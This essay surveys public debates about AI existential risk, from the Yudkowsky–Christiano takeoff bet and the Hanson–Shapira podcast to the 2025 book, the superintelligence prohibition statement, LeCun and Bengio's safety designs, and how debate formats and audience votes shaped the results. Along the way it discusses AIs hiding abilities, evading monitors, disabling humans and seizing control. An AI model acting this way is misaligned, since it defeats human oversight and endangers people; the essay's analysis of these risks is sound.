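Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas output now grows by nearly 3 per cent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Christiano's scenario is called a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with the one Yudkowsky expected. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a revolutionary machine, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one that is already very useful. People would then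 see the change coming and could test weaker systems first. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky thought that growth figures could stay normal almost to the end, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market until it was too late and a scheming AI might hide its abilities. He also returned to his 2008 example of the human brain, where a modest change had brought enormous new abilities. Christiano answered that evolution could leave large gains untouched for a long time because it had not been selecting for technology, while companies that want useful AI will take such gains as soon as they can. Yudkowsky agreed that this should change the curve somewhat, but not that it made a gradual rise the most likely outcome.

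The next step was to find something about the next few years on which their predictions differed. MIRI's index of the conversations lists near-term AI predictions among the subjects of their last exchange, which ran from 19 October to 27 November. Both men expected current trends to continue for a while, and Yudkowsky expected them to break close to the end of the world, too late for anyone to collect on a bet.

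Christiano studied spending and revenue, while Yudkowsky cared about what AI could do and had little interest in who profited. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and asked Yudkowsky to choose the question. Yudkowsky thought Christiano should write down what he expected over the next five years so that Yudkowsky could look for something to dispute.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to pin down their disagreement when they tried particular cases. Christiano guessed that machine translation revenue would grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky could imagine a sudden jump in users, but was much less sure that anyone would make large profits. Christiano would have been surprised if romantic chatbots reached $1 billion in annual revenue before self-driving cars reached $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots getting there first, but worried that existing self-driving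 technology might earn the $10 billion in some lightly regulated niche. Christiano suspected that if he did forecast such things better, Yudkowsky would ask what they had to do with superintelligence.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as the subject of their bet. Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Christiano added in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that silver or bronze would not surprise him, and that the chance of AI solving the hardest problem was below 4 per cent.

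A gold medal would have been stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the lack of one would have been for Christiano's. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16 per cent, a gold medal would be twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's. The lack of one would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1, because both men thought that outcome could easily happen.

They also left the deadline unclear. A commenter who is evidently Christiano wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the two had sometimes meant the end of 2025 and sometimes that summer's contest. He hoped to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

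AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, which favours Yudkowsky's number. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result showed little that was new. A Google system had already solved a medium-hard problem from another elite contest that spring, and AI still could not solve the olympiad problem that Epoch AI calls "brutal". Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, but it was gradual, much as he thought it would be. The bet tested how soon AI would reach a certain level, although the two men had been arguing about how suddenly it would improve.

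### Shapira prepares for Hanson

Shapira debated Hanson for two hours in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, which announced the recording, Shapira put his own estimate of the chance of doom at around 50 per cent and Hanson's at under 1 per cent. Shapira had read nearly everything Hanson had written about the danger and had practised an ideological Turing test, in which you try to state an opponent's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it.

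*Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (Shapira, 2024) contains about 30 per cent of the conversation, with commentary by Shapira. Shapira chose the clips and then spent five hours improving his arguments, so the commentary contains replies that Hanson never had a chance to answer.

The preparation helped Shapira understand that Hanson thought people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, and that Hanson expected AIs to respect human money and property. Shapira also avoided Yudkowsky's mistake of treating Hanson as someone who simply extended old curves. He explained that Hanson's model already includes sudden jumps, and that Hanson expected one to cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to two months.

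Shapira handled Hanson's account of culture less well. Hanson argued that humans overtook other animals because they could recognize what was worth copying from one another and copy it successfully. In his commentary, Shapira answered with the phrase "monkey see monkey do", which leaves out the ability to choose what to copy. He had a better reply to Hanson's remark that the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention, writing that an innovation would spread inside one enormous AI in under a millisecond. That follows from Hanson's own model, but only if there is one enormous AI, which Hanson doubted.

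They also argued about how to calculate the risk. Hanson listed seven steps that must all happen, including a weak system improving enormously, its values changing, and both humans and other AIs failing to stop it. If each has a 50 per cent chance and they are independent, the total is 0.5^7, or about 0.8 per cent. Shapira objected that they are not independent, since a system that has improved enormously and whose values have changed is also likely to evade its monitors. If the first two steps have a 50 per cent chance each, and together they make each of the other five 90 per cent likely, the total is about 15 per cent. Hanson accepted the principle and rightly asked what underlying event would link the steps. Shapira answered that it was superintelligence itself, which returned them to their original disagreement.

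Hanson misread Shapira most clearly when Shapira described an AI that gives a business a script for making money. Someone runs the script, and it creates more agents that nobody can stop. Hanson asked whether the main point was that people "could get bad advice". Shapira said this was a poor description, because the human only presses a key and the AI does the rest. Hanson changed it to people authorising bad projects, which was closer, and then gave his real reason for not worrying, which was that billions of AIs at similar levels would keep one another in check. Shapira was partly to blame for the misreading, because his example begins with an AI giving advice.

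Hanson misunderstood another example in a similar way. When he said that law could protect people living among AIs, Shapira mentioned his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson answered as if the question were about travel, saying that even in 1935 a week's visit to Germany might have been safe. Shapira later wrote that he should have said that Poland stood for the whole world, with nowhere else to go.

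Shapira thought the debate had revealed two cruxes. One was whether a single mind could become vastly better than humanity at reaching goals, or such ability always comes from a whole society accumulating innovations. This looks like a crux for both men, because Hanson's confidence in rival AIs depends on none of them getting far ahead.

The other question was whether economic data would give enough warning. Hanson planned to watch how fast AI took over jobs, and expected any acceleration to take about five years rather than a weekend. Shapira compared AI to early humans, who took over other species' niches before those species could evolve a defence. Hanson replied that other species had been very poor at monitoring and coordinating, whereas people have institutions that watch for threats. Shapira wrote afterwards that tigers that noticed the Industrial Revolution would still have evolved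 far too slowly to save themselves. It is less clear that this question is a crux for Hanson, who also said that little can be done about AI's dangers before people have concrete systems to test. Learning that the warning would come late might not change what he would do now.

Shapira worded both cruxes, and the published highlights do not show Hanson agreeing to the wording. Near the end, Hanson said he was still "not very clear" about the scenario that worried Shapira most, and that it was not the one he had expected. He suggested that Shapira write a short essay describing it, which an opponent could read beforehand. Shapira had been able to study years of Hanson's writing, but Hanson had nothing similar to study. Hanson had asked for one scenario, and Shapira pointed to AISafety.info, a website he described as a "giant fractal" of counterarguments.

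## 2025 and 2026: a book, a call for prohibition and a second Facebook dispute

Hanson had asked Shapira for a written account of the disaster that worried him. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is short for the conditional claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everybody on Earth will die.

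Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence by roughly current methods, everyone will die. They do not claim that someone is certain to build one, that the chatbots of 2025 were about to kill anyone, or that nobody could ever build one safely. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can accept the claim, much as we accept that everyone would die if the Moon fell on us. To refute the claim, a critic has to show how people could build a superintelligence by those methods and survive.

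Yudkowsky and Soares also helped their institute, MIRI, write a shorter statement of the case. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Its conclusion is slightly weaker than the book's title, since it calls extinction the "expected outcome" of building such a system with current methods.

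### Which criticisms reach the claim

Some critics complained that the book presents machines as all-knowing and all-powerful without showing how computers would get there. They were disputing the "if" in the title, whether anyone can build such a machine. Doubt about that could be a good reason not to worry, but it does not rebut the claim that everyone would die if someone did build one. The critics also exaggerated what the argument requires, because a machine can beat people at everything without knowing everything, as chess programs beat grandmasters without having seen every possible game.

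Bensinger and colleagues do argue for the "if". They would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They point to the board game Go, where AI had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, and about a year later never lost one against the best. Go is a favourable example, though, because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times, which is impossible with a war or an economy.

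*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) does challenge the book's conditional claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. If the case needs three answers that nobody has established, nobody is entitled to say flatly that everyone dies. But the questions may still be settled in the book's favor. Even if they are independent and each has only an even chance of that, the chance of disaster, if someone builds a superintelligence, is one in eight. That would refute the certainty in the book's title but still be a very good reason not to build one.

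Kraus begins with a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". The book isn't fatalistic, though readers who remember the post may expect it to be. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can prevent the disaster, and they propose strict international controls on computer chips. A critic who accuses them of giving up is responding to the post instead of the book. Yudkowsky is partly to blame for this, since he published the post only seven months after correcting Ngo for making his view sound like surrender.

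### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier accepts that AI systems stand a real chance of taking over the world. But Collier objects that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp rise from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely mentions this idea, let alone defends it.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They argue that engineers can learn from mistakes with an AI too weak to overpower people, but will not survive a mistake with one strong enough to do so. Collier replies that passing this test is hopeless only if the strong AI is so unlike the weaker ones that researchers can learn nothing about it by studying them. She argues that if AI improves continuously, researchers can learn most of what they need along the way.

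Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier reported the reply and disagreed with it. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Hanson in 2008, when he allowed that an intelligence explosion lasting two years would be enough for his core argument.

A hypothetical example shows how much the speed of AI progress matters. Suppose a safety method that worked on one generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of working on the next, and people can repair every failure until AI becomes strong enough to take over. The first generation that strong then carries a 5 per cent risk. After a sudden leap, the same method might work only half the time, so gradual progress helps a great deal. But later generations are dangerous too, and over ten dangerous generations the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per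 cent.

Yudkowsky is right that there must be a first system able to defeat humanity, however slowly it arrives, but Collier is right that the case for near-certain death needs a further argument if there is no sudden jump in capability. The dispute depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one, and the evidence so far favours Collier. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and Collier points out that it has spent years in that range.

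### New machines and an old conclusion

Collier also complains that Yudkowsky has kept the same conclusion even though the technology has changed completely. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its values to warp as it rewrote itself. In the book, he and Soares stress that companies grow AI through training without understanding the result, and again conclude that its values will be alien.

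A conclusion can survive the loss of its first argument, but the new argument needs to be checked too, and Collier gives reasons to doubt this one. Today's models learn human values from human writing, and when they misbehave, their motives tend to look familiar. The book's example of a strange AI is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier compares Sydney to a jealous ex-girlfriend and notes that developers have since made such hostility very rare.

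Collier's other example is weaker. Collier writes that chatbots flatter their users because flattery increases engagement, which makes money. That explains why a company might end up with a flattering model, but the training also produced behaviour that many users and developers did not want, which is roughly what the book warns about. Collier also accepts that the methods that brought Sydney under control may not work on much more capable systems.

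The book's fifth chapter answers five reasons why an AI might spare us, among them that people could be useful to it, could trade with it or could make good pets. Collier objects that all five were already familiar in 2008. An answer to an old objection can still be right, and Collier declines to say which answers fail. Collier is really objecting that the book answers old opponents instead of current ones, such as researchers who expect several competing AIs to grow stronger over years.

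Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring, although the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Such a low limit is much easier to justify if a clever AI could improve itself on very little hardware than if danger comes only from huge systems that rivals can watch.

### A prohibition with two conditions

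On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter statement. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. The institute added that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve major problems.

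The prohibition therefore applies only to superintelligence and could be lifted once its conditions are met. The objection that it would deprive us of new medicines holds only if those medicines require superintelligence. Critics who call the ban permanent have to show that its conditions can never be met. They could cite Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, honest scientists will never agree that it is safe.

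Supporters blurred the conditions as well. In Asia Times, a signatory described the statement as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and wrote that the signatories wanted superintelligence research to stop, but the statement concerns development. If all the research stopped, scientists could hardly learn enough to reach the agreement needed to lift the prohibition.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put "ban" in its headline but gave the safety condition in its first sentence. Its opening left out the other condition, public support. Under the safety condition alone, scientists would decide when the prohibition ends. Adding the public support condition means the public could refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe.

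The conditions have weaknesses. Nobody has said what share of scientists makes a broad consensus, or who would count them. And no one can be sure before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence, so a government would probably have to set its limit lower and stop some systems that the signatories would allow. Under LeCun's method of building a little, testing and correcting, the evidence that would convince scientists may come only from building something close to the prohibited superintelligence.

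Enforcement came up again a year later. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced AI and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's point is a fair objection to the proposal, but it gives no reason to think the danger is unreal. The amount of surveillance needed also depends on how many chips the limit allows. Inspectors can find a data centre with tens of thousands of chips fairly easily, but to enforce the book's limit of eight they would have to inspect a great many ordinary offices.

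The worried side overstated what the signatures showed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that the accompanying polls and a coalition including five Nobel laureates and public figures from left and right created "a powerful consensus opinion about the risks of AI". The signatories agreed on a policy, but people can sign the same text for very different reasons, as interviews with signatories of the 2023 letter showed. A duke's signature is some evidence of public support, but it isn't evidence about whether scientists can control a superintelligence.

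### LeCun and Bengio on goals

In February 2026 LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook again. LeCun criticised Bengio for wanting AI without goals, and Bengio replied that he objected to goals that are hidden and uncontrolled. The report of this exchange is machine-written, so it is more reliable for the gist than for their exact words.

LeCun no longer worked for Meta. He had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to form a startup, according to Phong Ngo's *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (2026). Critics could no longer attribute his views to Meta's interests, but his new company's prospects depended on an alternative to language models. Bengio also had a stake, having founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop a design he calls Scientist AI.

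Bengio and his colleagues described Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part proposes theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system does not bet on its favourite theory. It weighs the answer from each theory by how probable that theory is:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

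Suppose an AI agent wants to release a modified bacterium to clean up an oil spill. The most likely theory, at 70 per cent, implies no risk of serious harm. A second, at 20 per cent, implies a risk of 1 per cent, and a third, at 10 per cent, implies a risk of 50 per cent. Weighting each risk by the probability of its theory gives 0 + 0.002 + 0.05, or 5.2 per cent. If people have set the limit at 1 per cent, the Scientist AI blocks the release, even though the most likely theory implies no risk. Bengio hopes to use the design for research and as this kind of guardrail on other AI systems.

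LeCun's objective-driven AI does act. Its world model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a set of cost functions scores the predicted results. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Some cost functions describe the task and others act as guardrails. A delivery robot that could save time by driving through a crowd would take the road instead, because the safety cost would outweigh the time saved. In 2019, LeCun had wanted to add similar terms to the objective of Russell's coffee robot.

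Both designs depend on a learned model of the world, keep that model separate from the rules about what is acceptable, and check an action before it is carried out. Neither man trusts a language model to be safe merely because it has learned to imitate people or please them.

LeCun and Bengio differ over whether the central system should pursue goals. LeCun wants a planner with the right objectives, and Bengio wants a predictor that makes no plans. LeCun's description was accurate about one component of Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, which is meant to have no goals of its own, but it misstated Bengio's complaint. Bengio's guardrail is useful only if people use it to supervise systems that do have goals.

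Some of the confusion came from the word "goal", which can mean the measure that training rewards, the task a user sets, or an outcome that the system plans to reach. Scientist AI has a goal in the first sense, because training rewards accurate predictions, and in the second sense whenever someone asks it a question. Bengio wants to keep it from having goals in the third sense.

LeCun's design offers an answer to the problem of hidden goals, because people can read the cost functions that engineers write. Some of its cost functions are learned, though, and those are harder to read. It is less clear whether the design deals with uncontrolled goals, since Russell's coffee robot had a fully visible objective and still had a reason to disable the human.

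Both designs fail if they wrongly predict that a harmful plan is safe. If the delivery robot does not recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a person, its safety cost is zero and it drives on. Searching through many plans makes such a failure more likely. If an agent considers 500 harmful plans and the safety check misses each one independently with a chance of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. An agent looking for the lowest-cost plan may well choose it. Bengio's guardrail has this problem as much as LeCun's, since it too must evaluate plans that a capable agent has found by searching.

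Neither LeCun nor Bengio had changed his views much by the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's plans for his new company, AMI Labs. In November, CBS News quoted Bengio as saying, "We're racing towards huge dangers." Synapse's *LLMs are dumb. Superintelligence won't arrive by scaling them up* (2026) presents LeCun as still doubting that language models will lead to real intelligence. If they do, his safer machine may arrive too late to help.

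### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent dispute of late 2026 began after a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. On 20 September the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, and they argued in long open letters instead.

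Alexander opened his challenge by complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) answered that he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But Alexander's "us" referred to a group, so Pinker's denial about Alexander alone did not answer the complaint.

Pinker's earlier words support part of the complaint. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him criticizing people as well as ideas. He said that the people who discuss the threat share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which had "jumped the shark". In the same passage he also makes a proper argument, that their conclusions depend on a long chain of doubtful assumptions, and Alexander's anger does not weaken it.

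Pinker objected that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans, and he said his argument needed only these claims.

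"Omniscience" is a straw man, for the same reason that "all-knowing" was when critics applied it to the book. Alexander's reply also has a gap, because a score that goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5 rises every time but never reaches 100. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but answers that nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below the human level. This is a strong reply, especially as he could add that an unreleased OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

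He also answered the charge that intelligence is not one thing. He wrote that abilities tend to go together in people, rats and primates, and that the AI models that translate best are also the best at sonnets and political forecasts. This is good evidence that general ability is a useful idea, but it does not address Pinker's point about experiments. A brilliant machine trying to develop a new drug may still have to wait for cells to grow, which would affect how quickly it could gain power over us.

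Alexander misread Pinker's record in one place. He accused Pinker of finding it implausible, at each stage, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was, and his evidence included Pinker's 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." But someone can doubt that AI will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve. Pinker's other guesses fit the accusation better. In 2022, for example, he doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two.

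Pinker made a similar mistake about dates. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker gives Alexander's odds of extinction, between one in five and one in three, then writes that Alexander has given no dates but that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was about six weeks away. A reader would naturally take this as the year of the extinction. However, *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

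Pinker did mention that the authors' median dates were later. 2027 can be the most likely single year even if most of the probability lies after it, which can put the median well after 2027. Alexander recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book but said he was much less certain of its main claim, so an argument against certain doom does not refute his one-in-four estimate.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Alexander's best evidence concerned the direction, and Pinker's best objection, about the need for experiments, concerned the speed, so each could have accepted the other's strongest point without giving up his own.

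### Opponents who wrote one text

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of the 2023 pause letter, had a comparable disagreement with *AI 2027* and handled it differently. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that it is "hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

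Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Both camps agree that alignment is unsolved and should not be the only defence, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that life would stop being normal if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, arrived within a decade. They doubt that it will, because they think building it would require slow feedback from the real world. The three writers from the *AI 2027* camp gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They expect other controls to fail against superhuman AI unless someone solves alignment.

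The text marks such differences next to each agreement to show where one camp's acceptance stops. But a forecast that both camps accepted could still be inaccurate. Both thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By the end of 2026, AI had come close to doing so, if mathematics counts as science.

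## What each format rewarded, and what audience votes show

The joint text on *AI 2027* could be edited until both camps accepted each sentence. At the Munk Debate, each speaker had three minutes to rebut two opponents, and the audience was told to applaud when the clock reached zero, according to Video Highlight. Such rules affect how easily speakers can find out what an opponent means, and whether they gain anything by trying.

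| Exchange | Who chose the question | Length of a turn | Restating the other side | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street debate, 2011 | Agreed in advance | Five minutes to open, then open conversation | Optional | Audience, on paper |
| Facebook thread, 2019 | LeCun, then anyone who commented | No limit | Optional | Nobody |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 | The participants | No limit | Ngo wrote summaries for correction | Nobody |
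| Extinction statement, 2023 | Center for AI Safety | One sentence | No room for it | Each person who considered signing |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | The organisers | Six minutes to open, three to rebut | Optional | Audience, by email |
| Hanson and Shapira, 2024 | Host and guest | No limit within two hours | Optional | Nobody |

The rules of each format are documented, but their effects are harder to establish because different people argued about different questions in each one. Ngo and Yudkowsky cleared up more misunderstandings than the speakers in Toronto did, but they agreed on much more to begin with. Most claims about what a format makes easy or hard are therefore plausible inferences from a few cases.

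### Motions and short turns

A for-or-against motion makes opinions easy to count, but the count doesn't show why people hold them. Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* presents a debate on a resolution that AI threatens humanity's survival and that government must actively address the threat. Because the resolution combines a claim about risk with a claim about policy, someone who fears extinction but distrusts government has to vote no, along with someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

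The Munk motion contained only one claim, but its ambiguity could have affected the vote. A listener who put the risk at 1 per cent all evening might have voted against the motion at the start and for it at the end because Tegmark had persuaded her that any risk above zero was enough.

The Jane Street motion was more precise. It stated that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. According to the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, the moderator said there had been "a whole debate to get to this statement". But Yudkowsky began by admitting he had forgotten the exact wording, and Hanson supplied it from memory.

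Short turns leave little time to restate an opponent's view. At 150 words a minute, a three-minute turn allows about 450 words. A speaker who spends 75 words summarising each of two opponents has used a third of the turn before answering either, and the opponents cannot correct the summaries until they next speak.

Yudkowsky had a similar problem at Jane Street. He spent most of his five-minute opening explaining what his institute meant by "singularity" and that its case did not require technological progress to accelerate. His time ran out just after he described the scenario he expected, in which a small team builds a self-improving AI in a basement. He had prevented a likely misreading but had hardly begun to argue that the scenario would happen.

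The open conversation that followed was more productive. After a question from the audience, Hanson said he should "actually admit" that one scenario fitted Yudkowsky's concerns much better. If computing were already cheap when a group first emulated a human brain, that group could run many fast copies before anyone else. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, and a speaker who cared only about votes would have had little reason to mention it.

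One listener, commenting on the LessWrong post *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, wrote that Hanson often summarised Yudkowsky's last argument before replying, while Yudkowsky seemed to reply without a summary. The listener found Hanson "hugely more effective" and wondered whether the summaries were the reason, but admitted having less sympathy for Yudkowsky's view from the start. The transcript only partly supports the contrast. When Hanson explained the emulation scenario, Yudkowsky put it in his own words, and Hanson answered, "Exactly."

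### Threads, one-sentence letters and podcasts

Anyone with relevant knowledge can easily join a public comment thread. In 2019, that let Olds supply a missing argument and Bengio contribute his experience with neural networks that evaluate each other. But nobody in a thread has to answer anything, and several arguments run at once, so a good question can go unanswered. The participants' colleagues can also read the thread, which may be why LeCun and Russell spent part of it arguing over who had insulted whom, though they might have done the same in private.

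A one-sentence letter makes it easy to show agreement, but that agreement is hard to interpret. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people who had come to hear Soares speak at Harvard whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed, but only 57 per cent put the risk from unimpeded AI development at 40 per cent or more. At least 36 per cent therefore agreed with the statement while giving a lower estimate. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, but neither result shows how likely those people thought extinction was.

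In a two-hour podcast, a speaker has time to reject a summary and hear a better one, as Shapira did when Hanson asked whether the danger was bad advice. But the length makes the conversation hard to check afterwards, and many people will see only the highlights, which the host usually chooses.

*Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026) combined a podcast with a contest before an audience in Berkeley. Shapira defended three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will not align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. Challengers faced him one at a time, and the audience voted on when to replace them. Dividing the case into three claims shows which one a challenger rejects. But because challengers could be voted out at any moment, they probably did better with a quick attack than with patient questions about what Shapira meant.

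### The vote in Toronto

Before the Munk Debate, 67 per cent of the audience backed the motion that AI poses an existential threat and 33 per cent opposed it. 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds, a figure Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the result a draw, and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot within 24 hours. Von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, counted the hands visible behind the stage and found almost a tie. He also reported that support had fallen to 61 per cent, a figure that circulated before the final count. The final result, which a commenter later copied from the organisers' page, was 64 per cent for the motion and 36 per cent against.

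Even the size of the swing varies between accounts. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gave the sceptics a gain of four points, while Munk Debates now lists three. Rounding could explain this, since a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent is 3.8 points, but only three if both figures are rounded first.

Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote measured the net swing, which was three points. If 20 per cent had moved from yes to no and 17 per cent from no to yes, the swing would have been the same, even though more than a third of the audience had changed their minds. So nobody can tell how many of the open-minded 92 per cent changed their votes.

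It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. The number of people who returned the emailed ballot is unknown, and a small difference in response rates between the two sides would be enough to produce the result. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and all kept their opinions. If every opponent replied but 83 supporters did not, the final count would be 587 to 330, or 64 per cent to 36.

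More realistically, many people on both sides would have ignored the email. If half the opponents and 44 per cent of the supporters replied, the count would be about 295 to 165, which is again 64 per cent to 36. A six-point gap in response rates is plausible. People who thought their side had done well might have been keener to vote, though no one has checked.

### Winning with a minority

The sceptics won the Munk Debate although nearly two-thirds of those who voted still disagreed with them. Under the rules, the side that gains support wins, whatever its final share. This prevents a side from winning by filling the hall with its friends, but it tends to favour whichever side starts behind, since that side has more people to win over and fewer to lose.

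The effect can be large enough to explain the whole result in Toronto. If one voter in ten had switched sides at random, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, taking support from 67 to 63.6 per cent, which rounds to 64. The sceptics would have won by the official margin even if neither side's arguments had persuaded anyone.

The rule may also favour certain kinds of argument. Econlib (2020) suggests that the best way to win votes is to make a superficially convincing point that the audience can easily grasp and has rarely heard, because familiar arguments have already influenced the first vote. Von Wendt, by contrast, believed that Mitchell had benefited in Toronto from familiar ideas, such as that people have always feared new technology. After months of warnings about AI, the sceptics' case may well have been fresher, but the ballot did not record why voters changed their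 minds.

### Other counts

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33, so Hanson won by losing fewer votes. The moderator called it a "highly unscientific tally" and said that many more people were now undecided. Hanson replied, "Good. You should be undecided." As a share of the votes cast, support for Yudkowsky fell from 53 to 49 per cent, a swing about as small as the one in Toronto.

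A commenter on LessWrong noticed that 20 votes had disappeared, while the margin between the two men had changed by only six. If the missing voters had all kept their original opinions, their votes could easily have reversed the result. Hanson also played down his win, writing that it "probably says little about me" because contrarians usually win such debates.

Hanson had also won a debate against the economist Bryan Caplan, whose votes fell from 42 to 25 while Hanson's rose from 10 to 20. Only seven votes disappeared and Hanson gained ten, so the numbers do not support the same commenter's view that missing votes could account for this win too.

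The choice of voters mattered more obviously in a 2016 debate in the New York series Intelligence Squared, on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports that support in the room rose from 30 to 59 per cent. Online, however, the motion lost by 87 votes to 57. Vice gives no earlier online vote, so the speeches may have moved those viewers too, but anyone who saw only one of the final counts would have got the wrong idea about the other audience. (The motion was about whether AI would deliver its benefits, so neither count measures fear of extinction.)

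| Debate | Before | After | Winner by swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, 2011 | 45 for, 40 against | 32 for, 33 against | Against |
| Intelligence Squared, 2016 (in the room) | 30% for, 41% against, 29% undecided | 59% for, 30% against, 11% undecided | For |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | 67% for, 33% against | 64% for, 36% against | Against |

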